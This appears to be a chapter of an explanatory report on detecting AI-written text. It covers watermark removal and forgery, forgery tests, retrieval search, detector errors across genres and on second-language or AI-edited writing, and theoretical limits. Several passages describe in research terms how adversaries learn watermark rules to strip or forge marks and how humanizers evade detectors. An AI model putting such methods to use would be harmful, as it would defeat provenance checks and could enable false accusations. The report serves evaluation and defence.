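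Forging a watermark, by contrast, gets harder as *h* increases. If *h* = 0, the whole language has one green list, which a forger can estimate by counting which words the model overuses. If *h* = 1, there is a separate list for each possible preceding token. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and *h* = 4, there are 10¹⁶ possible contexts, and a forger will see almost none of them often enough to learn their green lists.

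*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) measured both attacks on green-list schemes, and the ETH group later applied the same methods to SynthID-Text. The table gives the share of attempts that produced text of acceptable quality and fooled the detector at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Scheme | Preceding tokens used | Removed by plain paraphrase | Removed after learning the rules | Forged |
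|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 1–11% | 66–94% | 79–85% |
| Original green list | 1 | 26–38% | 77–85% | 82–96% |
| Green list using a sum | 3 | 71–92% | 96–98% | 54–77% |
| SelfHash | 3, plus the token itself | 0–3% | 76–90% | 80–87% |
| SynthID-Text | 4 | over 90% | nearly 100% | 4–15% |

SelfHash is unusual because it combines four tokens without needing all of them to survive. Its rule picks out one of the four, so changing another often leaves the colour the same. This also gives a forger fewer combinations to learn, so SelfHash doesn't avoid the trade-off as it had seemed to.

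Jovanović and colleagues argue that the trade-off disappears once an adversary has learned the watermark's rules. Someone who can predict which words are green can choose them to forge a watermark or avoid them to remove one. Learning the rules of a green-list scheme cost under $50 at the January 2024 price of ChatGPT's API. Knowing the rules raised the success rate of removing SelfHash watermarks from almost nothing to more than 80% on average.

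Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit from using learned rules. On green-list text, the best method that used them beat the best general rewriting method in two of four settings, by 13 and 3 percentage points, and lost narrowly in the other two. General rewriting already worked well in these settings, whereas Jovanović and colleagues had chosen long texts on which it usually failed. General rewriting also succeeded more often as *h* increased, as the trade-off predicts. The best general method produced an acceptable, unmarked text 59–63% of the time with one preceding token and 80% with three.

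The trade-off therefore applies when the adversary knows little about the watermark. SynthID-Text protects better against forgery than against removal. For a university, removal may be the less harmful failure, since it leaves the university no worse off than if there were no watermark, while a forged mark could support a false accusation.

### Forged marks and how to spot them

A forger might put a company's watermark on abusive text to damage the company's reputation. If a provider gave each customer a separate key, a forger could also try to incriminate a particular person. In the ETH tests, attempts to forge SynthID-Text succeeded 4% of the time after 30,000 queries to the model and 15% of the time after 90,000. A different detector, trained partly on the model's own writing, cut the 15% rate to 5%. The ETH group had not adapted its method to SynthID-Text, so a forger who did might succeed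 more often.

Success rates also vary greatly between studies. In tests by Li and colleagues, the detector accepted 98–100% of the green-list marks forged by one method, and 47–64% of the forgeries also passed a quality check. That method needs the model's scores for individual tokens, which a provider may not reveal. In the same comparison, the method developed by Jovanović and colleagues produced text that the detector accepted at most 1% of the time, although it had succeeded in more than 80% of attempts in their own tests, which used different models and set-ups.

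Even a key that attackers cannot learn does not prevent every forgery, because someone can still change a few words in a genuinely marked text. If a marked statement says that a medicine "does not cause liver damage", deleting "not" reverses the meaning and leaves nearly all the watermark in place. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, cites Pang and colleagues for the point that robust watermarks are inherently open to forgery. A mark that survives honest edits will also survive malicious ones, so a positive result cannot show that the model wrote the text in its current form.

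Forgeries based on learned rules leave traces. A forger learns from a limited sample of marked text, and so picks green tokens more often in common phrases than in rare ones. A forged text might have 75% green tokens in common phrases and 55% elsewhere, while a genuine text with the same total would have a more even spread. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, test for this by calculating the correlation S between whether each token is green and how common its phrase is. In the simplest case, for a genuine text of T tokens, √T × S behaves like a z-score centred on zero.

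The watermark has almost no effect on very fixed phrases, such as "United States of America", so even genuine text may show a correlation. In such cases, the provider generates a new continuation with its model from the opening of the suspect text and compares the correlations in the two texts.

The test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.1 gives a score of 2.2 at 500 tokens, which is too low to label the text forged at the 1% level, and 5.5 at 3,000 tokens. When Gloaguen and colleagues allowed 1% of genuine texts to be wrongly labelled as forged, their test caught 16–62% of forgeries at 500 tokens and more than 90% at 3,000, or about 2,250 words. Several texts from the same source can be combined to reach that length, but one short essay would often be inconclusive. The test cannot help if the key leaks, and a forger who learns the lists more evenly might avoid leaving these traces.

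### Marking the meaning

One response to paraphrasing is to base the watermark on the meaning of the preceding text rather than its exact words. In SIR, one such scheme, a second model converts that text into numbers representing its meaning, and these numbers determine which words the text generator favours next. If "The firm dismissed its accountant" becomes "The company fired its bookkeeper", the numbers should change little, so the detector will count mostly the same words as favoured.

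Han and colleagues combined SIR with SynthID-Text. Their detector gives each text the score

s = δ(m + 1)/2 + (1 − δ)g,

where m measures agreement with the meaning-based preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, g is the average g-value, and δ sets the balance between them. A paraphrase pushes g towards 0.5 but should leave m fairly high. Across their attacks, F1 improved by 11.1% on average. After the light paraphrase with reordering, the detection rate hardly changed, at 90%, but the false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. That would still mean 450 wrongly flagged essays at the university.

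Generating text took 12.9 seconds per item, compared with 6.1 for SynthID-Text alone, because a second model also has to process the text. Han and colleagues also note that enforcing consistency of meaning makes the output less varied and less natural. Another scheme, SemStamp, marks whole sentences by meaning. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, it survives paraphrasing but requires extra sampling, which also slows generation.

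Meaning-based marks have done less well under stronger rewriting. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SIR's detector recognised 55–91% of texts before rewriting, depending on which model had generated them. Rewriting by a language model then removed the mark from 69–96% of the detected texts, about the same range as for the other schemes. Han and colleagues offer a proof that their hybrid mark survives any change that preserves meaning, but it assumes that such a change barely affects the numbers representing meaning. The results for SIR suggest that this assumption often fails in practice.

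### Searching the provider's records

Providers can also search their stored output for a near match to the text being checked. This can work even after a paraphrase, because the new version usually keeps many distinctive words. Krishna and colleagues compared two search methods. One uses numerical summaries of meaning, and the other, BM25, is a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare shared words. The software reports a match if the most similar stored text scores above a threshold.

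BM25 worked better than the summaries of meaning. In a collection of 9,000 answers by three models, it found 94–96% of the most heavily paraphrased answers at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75–85% for the summaries. The paper's watermark test caught 51–56% of such answers from the two watermarked models. But the search worked poorly on short texts. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and its performance levelled off at about 50 tokens.

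Mixing AI text with human writing makes it harder to detect by searching stored AI text than by checking for a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that searching matched or beat their watermark on fully paraphrased texts, but did worse when marked passages were scattered through a human document. The added writing makes the whole document less like any stored text, while a watermark detector can focus on the marked span.

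Storage is not a serious obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take up about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Searching a month of it would take 130 seconds on a laptop and much less on a company's servers.

False matches are harder to control as the collection grows. Suppose each stored text has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of closely resembling a particular human essay. A search of 15 million texts would wrongly match 1.5% of human essays, but a search of 2 billion would wrongly match 86%. To prevent this, the provider would have to require closer matches, which would miss more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged their collection from 1 million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases they detected fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-like passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-like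 ones. ChatGPT's 2 billion monthly visits in 2023 would have produced a collection more than 100 times larger. Krishna and colleagues expect longer texts and better search methods to limit this decline, but only a provider could test this at full scale.

Some matches would correctly show that a model had output a text, but not that it had composed it. A model may have reproduced the Gettysburg Address for someone, which would put Lincoln's words in the collection. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to catch such cases. That would not help a student who had asked a model to proofread an original essay, because the corrected version would be in the collection and the essay would match it almost perfectly. Such light corrections would leave barely any detectable watermark, as the earlier example of 20 changed tokens showed.

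The search also puts other users' privacy at risk, because an outsider could submit guesses about what a private chat contained and learn something from even a yes-or-no answer. Krishna and colleagues propose limiting access to trusted users such as teachers and restricting the number of searches. Deleting old conversations would protect privacy better, but a provider that kept them for only 30 days could not identify an essay from the previous term. Providers also cannot search text from models that people run on their own computers.

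## Why do detectors work on some kinds of writing and fail on others?

A style detector learns how AI and human writing differ in its training examples, but that difference varies with genre, length, language, period and the model that wrote the text. A change between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts it classifies is called domain shift. The best commercial detectors now handle most ordinary English prose of a few hundred words. They do worse on very short texts, and they often flag human writing that a model has edited.

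### How a change of domain causes errors

Suppose a detector gives human essays an average score of 0 and AI essays an average score of 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of the human essays and catches 95% of the AI ones. A university then uses the detector on lab reports, whose formal wording adds 1 to every score. The two groups are as far apart as before, with an AUROC of 0.998, but the detector now wrongly flags 9% of the human reports. Raising the threshold to 3.33 would bring that back down to 1%.

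Moving the threshold would not help if human and AI lab reports are more alike than human and AI essays. If AI reports scored only 2 on average and human reports 0, the detector would catch 37% of the AI reports at a 1% false positive rate.

Misplaced thresholds occur in practice. The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.999 on a collection of 669,008 academic texts but wrongly flagged 10.6% of the human-written ones.

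Mady and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, trained detectors on HC3 Plus, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of human texts a detector clears and the share of AI texts it catches. Detectors built on two standard neural networks, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 98.3% and 99.5% on new answers. On translated, summarised and paraphrased texts, both fell by 12 to 13 points, to about 86%. The researchers then tried the detectors on English texts from five other sources without changing the thresholds:

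| Source | BERT: human texts wrongly flagged | BERT: AI texts caught | RoBERTa: human texts wrongly flagged | RoBERTa: AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 84.7% | 51.6% | 89.3% |
| How-to guides | 6.6% | 68.1% | 49.2% | 79.3% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 72.4% | 46.1% | 93.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 41.5% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 49.8% | 0.7% | 79.3% |

The two detectors had the same training data and similar average accuracy across the five sources, yet they failed on different kinds of writing. A user could not have predicted this from their near-perfect scores on HC3 Plus. Both had learned from the answers of a single chatbot, far narrower training than a commercial detector gets.

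A detector trained on one collection of answers to questions can do worse on another, even though both contain the same kind of writing. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a classifier based on counted features reached an AUROC of 0.9996 when its training and test texts came from the same collection, but only 0.86 or 0.90, depending on the training collection, when they came from different ones.

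Dugan and colleagues showed in 2024 how genre and model together affect detection. At a 5% false positive rate, RADAR caught at least 97% of ChatGPT's book passages, news articles, Reddit posts and encyclopedia entries, but only 0.4% of its film reviews. It also did poorly on other models' film reviews, probably because its training data contained little like them. OpenAI's 2019 classifier caught at least 96% of GPT-2's text in each of these five genres, but no more than 42% of GPT-4's. Among news articles alone, Binoculars caught between 0.1% and 100% of AI texts, depending on which model wrote them and how it selected each word.

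Adding the missing kind of text to the training data does not always work. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, training methods meant to help with rewritten text improved accuracy on that text by 0.5 to 1.4 points, but made the detector less robust on two broader collections. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* that in the 2026 ELOQUENT contest, AI text in dated or unusual registers often escaped detectors retrained on earlier evasion methods, and that adding genuine old prose to the training data did not fix this.

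### News, fiction, science and essays

Commercial detectors' error rates vary less between genres. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and had four models write counterparts to each. Each cell in the table below gives the share of human texts wrongly flagged, then the highest share of AI texts missed for any one model.

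| Kind of text | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
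| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the test texts. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them.

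Originality.ai did much worse with a single threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 and 16% of those by GPT-4.1. For both models, its average scores for human and AI text were closest together on novels. In 2026, Epoch AI tested a newer version, which missed almost no plainly prompted AI text but wrongly flagged 10% of human fiction. The company may have accepted more false alarms to catch more AI text. The fiction also differed, since Jabarian and Imas used excerpts from old novels and Epoch AI used short fiction by living or recent authors. Anand and colleagues also found Originality.ai's accuracy uneven, especially on fiction.

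When Epoch AI had models imitate particular writers, the three detectors missed 24–29% of the scientific imitations, 4–19% of the blog imitations and 1–5% of the fiction. Plainly prompted scientific text was almost always easy to catch. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, so a model with a few real examples to copy may show little of its own style. The false positive rate also varied by genre. In the tests by Pangram's makers described earlier, it was about 25 times as high on poems as on academic prose.

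*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both wrongly labelled very few as AI. The rates rose when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed", and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they lowered the required confidence as well.

An applicant is more likely to be falsely flagged than any single essay is, because each applicant submits several. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an applicant who wrote all six of their essays has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag. A student who submits dozens of assignments over a degree faces an even higher risk.

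### Code and other languages

Much less is known about code. Dugan and colleagues included none in their collection, and *StyleDecipher* (2025) lists training on code and then detecting AI prose among the challenging transfers. A style detector has fewer stylistic choices to measure in code, and watermarks are weak there, because the task often determines the next token.

Most of the tests described so far used only English, and a detector's error rate in English cannot be assumed to hold in another language. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai correctly classified 96% of Arabic articles overall but wrongly flagged 8% of the human-written ones. At that rate, the university in the earlier example would wrongly flag 720 of its 9,000 honest essays.

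### Short texts

A short text gives a detector less evidence. If each word adds a small, independent amount of evidence, the gap between the average human and AI scores, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length. If the gap is 4 standard deviations for 500-word passages, it would be 2 for 125-word passages and about 1.3 for 50-word passages. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch 95% of the 500-word AI passages, 37% of the 125-word ones and 14% of the 50-word ones.

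Pangram, the best commercial detector, does better than this simple model suggests. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages of under 50 words, 160 by humans and 160 by each AI model. Pangram's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 1 depending on the genre and model, while GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78. Pangram missed few AI passages, except for news written by two of the models.

False positives were more common on short texts than on long ones. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. At Pangram's rate, a site that screened a million short, human-written restaurant reviews would wrongly flag 25,000 of them. These percentages come from few texts, so the true rates could be quite different.

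Some detectors require a minimum length of text. Originality.ai returned a length error for some of the passages under 50 words, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison. OpenAI's withdrawn classifier needed 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 to 200 words of English. Many reviews and most social media posts are shorter than that. A platform could combine several posts from one account to get enough text, but this works only if the same person or model wrote them all.

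### People writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfair errors is a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran essays by Chinese learners of English through seven detectors. *More Human Than Human*, by willfaitel, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays on average, and that 97.8% were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by native speakers.

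Detectors that score text by its probability are especially prone to flagging English learners' writing as AI-generated, because writers with a limited vocabulary tend to use common words and simple constructions, which score as probable. A trained classifier can learn that simple English is often written by people, but only if its training data contains enough writing by learners.

Today's commercial detectors make far fewer false accusations overall than the 2023 figures suggest. But low error rates on novels, news and blogs do not show that the bias has gone, because fluent or professional writers produce most of these texts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 English abstracts published in 2013–15, and neither flagged any. This is mildly reassuring, because many scientists who publish in English learned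 it as a second language. However, the study did not identify these writers, and a published abstract has usually had more editing than a student's essay.

Karr and colleagues point to another risk for second-language writers, who may use AI to translate or polish their own work. Even a detector with no bias against their unaided English could then flag them more often than their classmates.

### Human writing that a model has edited

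Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite the older abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites and GPTZero flagged 38%. When the model wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero flagged 84%. The rewrites changed more than grammar, so their detection rates do not apply to a student who only has spelling mistakes corrected.

Suppose the university's rules allowed students to have a model revise their prose in this way, and 2,000 of the 9,000 honest students did so. At the rate in this study, Pangram would flag about 1,290 of them. The earlier estimate, which assumed all 9,000 wrote unaided, was two wrong flags. Permitted editing could therefore lead to far more false accusations than detector errors on unaided writing.

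Detectors differ widely in how they respond to edited text. Open detectors often miss it, as they did in Perrone and Romano's tests. In those tests, Binoculars kept more of its accuracy on stories than on news or general web text. Of the two commercial detectors, Pangram flagged more edited abstracts than GPTZero, but GPTZero flagged more edited text in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, the earlier study of extremely minor edits.

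Detection results also depend on which model edited the text. In the Arabic study, Originality.ai classified 92% of unedited human articles as human. That share fell to 23% after GPT-4o lightly polished the articles, but only to 90% after Claude Sonnet 4 did. Two students who asked for the same small corrections could get opposite results because they used different assistants.

Disguising AI text can carry less risk of being flagged than openly using AI to polish a draft. When Karr and colleagues put the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a commercial humanizer, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of them. The researchers did not check whether the humanizer changed the abstracts' meaning, and a student might still lose marks for errors in a humanized essay.

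### Accusations that did not stand

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, sued after the university found that he had used AI to write an essay. Judge Randy Sue Marber called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" on 28 January 2026 and ordered the university to clear his record, Newsday reports. According to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, Newby wrote the paper with help from the university's tutors, and his parents hired a lawyer because a second alleged offence could have meant expulsion.

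CBS News also says the court found that Newby had not used AI, but two law firms describe a narrower ruling. Steptoe says the court overturned the university's finding because the university had not considered Newby's evidence, and LCW adds that the administrator who made the original decision also handled the appeal. By their account, the judge faulted the university's procedure and did not have to decide how accurate AI detectors are.

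Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F for allegedly AI-generated work won an appeal without going to court. Such cases show that accusations can have serious consequences and that students can overturn them. But we can't use them to estimate how often accusations are wrong, because students who accept a penalty or lose an appeal rarely make the news.

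### Whether people now write more like AI

People who read a lot of AI text may start to copy its style, which would raise false positive rates even on work they wrote without AI. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of unaltered abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, while neither flagged any from 2013–15. These results fit this idea but do not establish it, because the people who wrote the later abstracts might have used AI.

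The increase varied by subject. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts. Across the recent abstracts and their AI rewrites, texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and texts with more numbers and symbols tended to score lower. This could make theology abstracts more likely to be flagged, but the subject's traditional style cannot explain most of the flags, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15.

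The journalists in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* kept a stable style, which is some evidence against a general change in how people write. To measure imitation of AI directly, researchers would need recent writing by people who demonstrably had no AI help, such as supervised exam essays.

### Testing a detector before using it

A detector's score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how it will do in a particular school or company. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts from the collection by Dugan and colleagues. With a sample that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Detector companies can also train on public collections.

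A university should test a detector on its own students' work. Assignments from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human-written, but they cannot show whether the writing students do without AI has since become more like AI text. The sample should therefore include recent supervised work as well, and cover a range of subjects, lengths and language backgrounds. Exam essays are only an approximate substitute for coursework, because writing conditions can also change style.

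Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate, which they call a "policy cap", and then setting each detector's threshold to stay below it. The university could set the threshold on half of its sample and test the same threshold on the other half, much as Mady and colleagues fixed their thresholds before moving to new texts. Choosing a threshold and measuring errors on the same texts makes a detector look more accurate than it is.

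The results need to be broken down by group. If the false positive rate were 4% for a tenth of the students and 0.1% for the rest, the overall rate would be only about 0.5%. Supporting a claim that a group's rate is at most 0.5% takes about 600 independent human texts from that group, with none flagged. A university with only 100 essays by second-language writers could not rule out a rate of 3% for them, even if the detector flagged none.

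The AI texts in the test should answer the same assignments and come from the models students currently use. Mady and colleagues' best detector caught 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 82.7% of a harder set by the later Gemini 3.0 Pro. The test should also include human drafts edited in ways the rules allow, and count any flag on them as a false positive. Jabarian and Imas recommend repeating such audits regularly and publishing the results, because an update to the detector or the models can make an earlier test obsolete.

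## Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

Yes, a detector can separate human from AI text only as well as the difference between the two kinds of writing allows. This limit has an exact formula, but nobody knows its value for real language models. The limit can be higher if the detector has several texts from the same source, or if the text is watermarked and the detector has the key. A separate theorem shows that, under two assumptions that other researchers dispute, an adversary can remove any watermark by turning the text into a different one of equal quality.

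### The distance between two kinds of writing

Suppose an exam question has only four possible answers, A to D. People give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. A detector can only choose which answers to flag. Flagging C and D catches 70% of the model's answers and wrongly flags 30% of people's. The difference is 40 percentage points, and no other choice gives a larger one.

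This largest possible difference is the total variation distance, or TV. It also equals half the sum of |M(x) − H(x)| over all possible texts x, where M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that the model and a person write x. In the example, that is ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Real essays work the same way, except that the number of possible texts is astronomically large. Whatever its method, a detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts, so

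detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

Schnell (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate in *Who Wrote This?*. If half of all texts are AI-generated, the lowest average error any detector can achieve is (1 − TV)/2, or 30% in the exam example. Perfect detection would need a TV of 1, meaning a person could never write any text a model might produce.

Sadasivan and colleagues used the inequality to limit the AUROC. If x is the false positive rate, the detection rate can be at most x + TV, and never more than 1. Integrating the smaller of these two values from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

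AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The table shows the limits for four distances. The last column applies them to the university in the earlier example, with 1,000 AI-written essays, 9,000 honest ones and a 1% false positive rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest innocent share of flagged students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 30% |
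| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 9% |

At a 1% false positive rate, even a perfect algorithm would miss about half the AI essays if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI essays were 0.5, which limits AUROC to 0.875. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The best detector may also fall short of the AUROC limit. In the exam example, the limit is 0.82, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.75. In general, the best AUROC lies between (1 + TV)/2 and the limit. By contrast, a detector can always reach the limit set by the basic inequality at one threshold. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains that someone who knew both distributions could do so by flagging every text that the model is more likely to write than a person is.

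### How far apart people and models are

The formula does not show that TV is small for any real model. If a detector works well, TV must be large, because the detection rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 flagged no human documents and missed about 3% of the AI ones, so the TV between the human and AI texts in that collection must have been at least about 0.97.

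A detector's poor performance does not prove that the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is small. After guided rewriting, one classifier caught 14.2% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, which shows only that TV was at least 0.13. A better detector might have caught the rest. Text composed largely from a base model often gets past Pangram and may be close to human text in this sense, but Pangram's misses don't prove that it is.

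Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models will come closer to human writing, and they present two experiments in support. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. There are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly, so they sorted all tokens into five classes and compared sequences of classes. The estimated TV fell as the model grew.

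This is weak evidence about today's assistants. Merging tokens into classes can hide differences but can't create them. If a model writes "large" wherever people write "big", and both words are in the same class, the difference disappears. The estimates are therefore lower limits on the true distance, and they can fall even if the true distance doesn't. GPT-2 is also a base model, without the post-training that moves an assistant's style away from human writing. Progress has not yet made the distance small for the assistants that most people use, but an adversary could train a model specifically to reduce it.

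The distance between human and AI writing also varies. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text, and that a model's output varies with its version and prompt. A general-purpose detector has to handle the human and AI distributions that are closest together, but a detector may do very well in a narrower setting. Schnell cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from a standardised graduate admissions test. They reported near-perfect results and found no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

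A detector can be seriously unfair to one group if the distance between the model's writing and that group's is small, even if the overall distance is large. Suppose the distance between a model's essays and those of a particular group of students is 0.1. A detector that catches 80% of the model's essays must then wrongly flag at least 70% of that group's. If the group is small, the university's overall false positive rate could still look acceptable.

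### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the pessimistic reading of the limit ignores how much text a detector can collect. Their example is a social media account with many posts. Suppose all n posts come from the same source, either a person or a model, and are independent of each other. There is some set of possible posts, A, that the model produces more often than people do, by a margin equal to TV. A detector can count how many of the n posts belong to A and place its threshold halfway between the average count for people and the average count for the model. A standard inequality then limits the chance of each kind of error to exp(−n·TV²/2). The distance between n human posts and n AI posts is therefore at least

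1 − 2exp(−n·TV²/2).

If the TV is 0.2 for a single post, no detector that judges posts one at a time can catch more than 21% of AI posts at a 1% false positive rate. With 200 independent posts judged together, the exponent is −4, so each error rate is at most 1.8% and the TV between the two sets of posts is at least 0.96. The number of posts needed grows with the inverse square of the single-post TV, as it does for a diluted watermark. Reaching the same error rates takes 800 posts at a TV of 0.1 and 80,000 at 0.01.

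This result describes the best possible detector, since nobody knows exactly which posts belong to A. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive how many texts a given AUROC requires, but they assume the best detector always reaches the AUROC limit, which is true only in special cases. The conclusion holds without that assumption, because two error rates of at most 1.8% guarantee an AUROC of about 0.98.

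In one of their experiments, the AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. That increase is surprisingly large, because a second independent text would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81 if scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example of lab reports. Something besides the extra text, such as a difference in training, may have helped. In another experiment, paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect than short ones.

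The result for 200 posts does not apply directly to one essay of 200 sentences. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for several essays per assignment. The words of an essay share a topic, a tone and a line of argument, and some add hardly any evidence because the words before them almost determine what they will be.

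Schnell adds that more text never makes the best possible detector worse, but that without further assumptions its error may not approach zero. Suppose a model writes half its essays exactly as a person would and the other half in a style no person uses. The distance between the model's writing and human writing is 0.5 whether each essay is one page long or fifty, because the essays in the human style are indistinguishable from a person's at any length. Five independent essays would help, since the chance that all five are in the human style is 1 in 32. But if a student always asks for the human style, collecting more essays doesn't help.

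Chakraborty and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for dependent texts. It measures dependence with a number ρ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and detection requires more text as ρ rises. If all the sentences in an essay depend on each other, their proof works only when ρ is below about half the TV, or 0.1 for a TV of 0.2. The dependence between sentences on one topic could easily exceed that. The reply is therefore much stronger for an account with thousands of separate posts than for a single essay.

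Length can still make imitation harder. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which base models are trained to reduce, adds up over the tokens of a text. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). For this bound to guarantee a TV of at most 0.2 over 500 tokens, a model's average divergence from human writing must be no more than 0.00016 per token. A model that is extremely close to human writing at each word could still be detectable over a few pages.

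A teacher can also gather evidence by asking the student about the essay. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator chooses each question based on the previous answers. The limit of (1 − TV)/2 still applies, but TV now measures the distance between whole conversations, and good questions can increase that distance. An oral exam can show whether the student understands the essay, which may be what the teacher most wants to know, but it does not reveal who wrote it.

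### What the key changes

With a watermark, the distance depends on whether the detector has the key. If a person and an ordinary model each write a twenty-word message by choosing every word at random from two equally good options, the distance between them is 0 and no style detector can tell them apart. If a secret key instead determines all twenty of the model's choices, the key holder knows in advance which message the model will write. A person would write that message by chance only about once in a million times, so the distance for the key holder is 0.999999. For someone who knows nothing about the key, every message is still equally likely, so the distance is still 0.

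Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a related objection to the limit. The software that runs a language model gets its "random" numbers from a formula, so the model can produce only a small fraction of all possible texts. Strictly speaking, the TV distance between its output and human writing is therefore almost 1, even without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that no practical detector could use the difference without knowing the formula's starting number. They define a computational version of TV that counts only tests a computer could run in a reasonable time. The AUROC limit then holds with a tiny correction. It doesn't apply to someone with the watermark key, because the key makes an otherwise infeasible test easy.

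Paraphrasing can bring the limit back for watermarked text. Suppose a paraphraser's versions of a passage are at a distance of 0.2 from the versions people would write with the same meaning. A watermark detector that flags 1% of the human versions can then catch at most 21% of the paraphraser's, however strong the original watermark was. If the paraphraser copied many phrases from the watermarked text, its versions would be further from human writing, and more of the watermark would survive.

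The many-samples argument also applies to watermarks. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes marks that are too weak to identify any single text or support an accusation against its author, but strong enough for a provider to estimate how much of a large collection, such as a website, its model wrote. Suppose marked texts have an average z-score of 0.5 and unmarked texts an average of 0. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch only about 3% of marked texts. But with 10,000 independent texts, the average score could be used to estimate the marked share with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

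### Marks that outsiders cannot find

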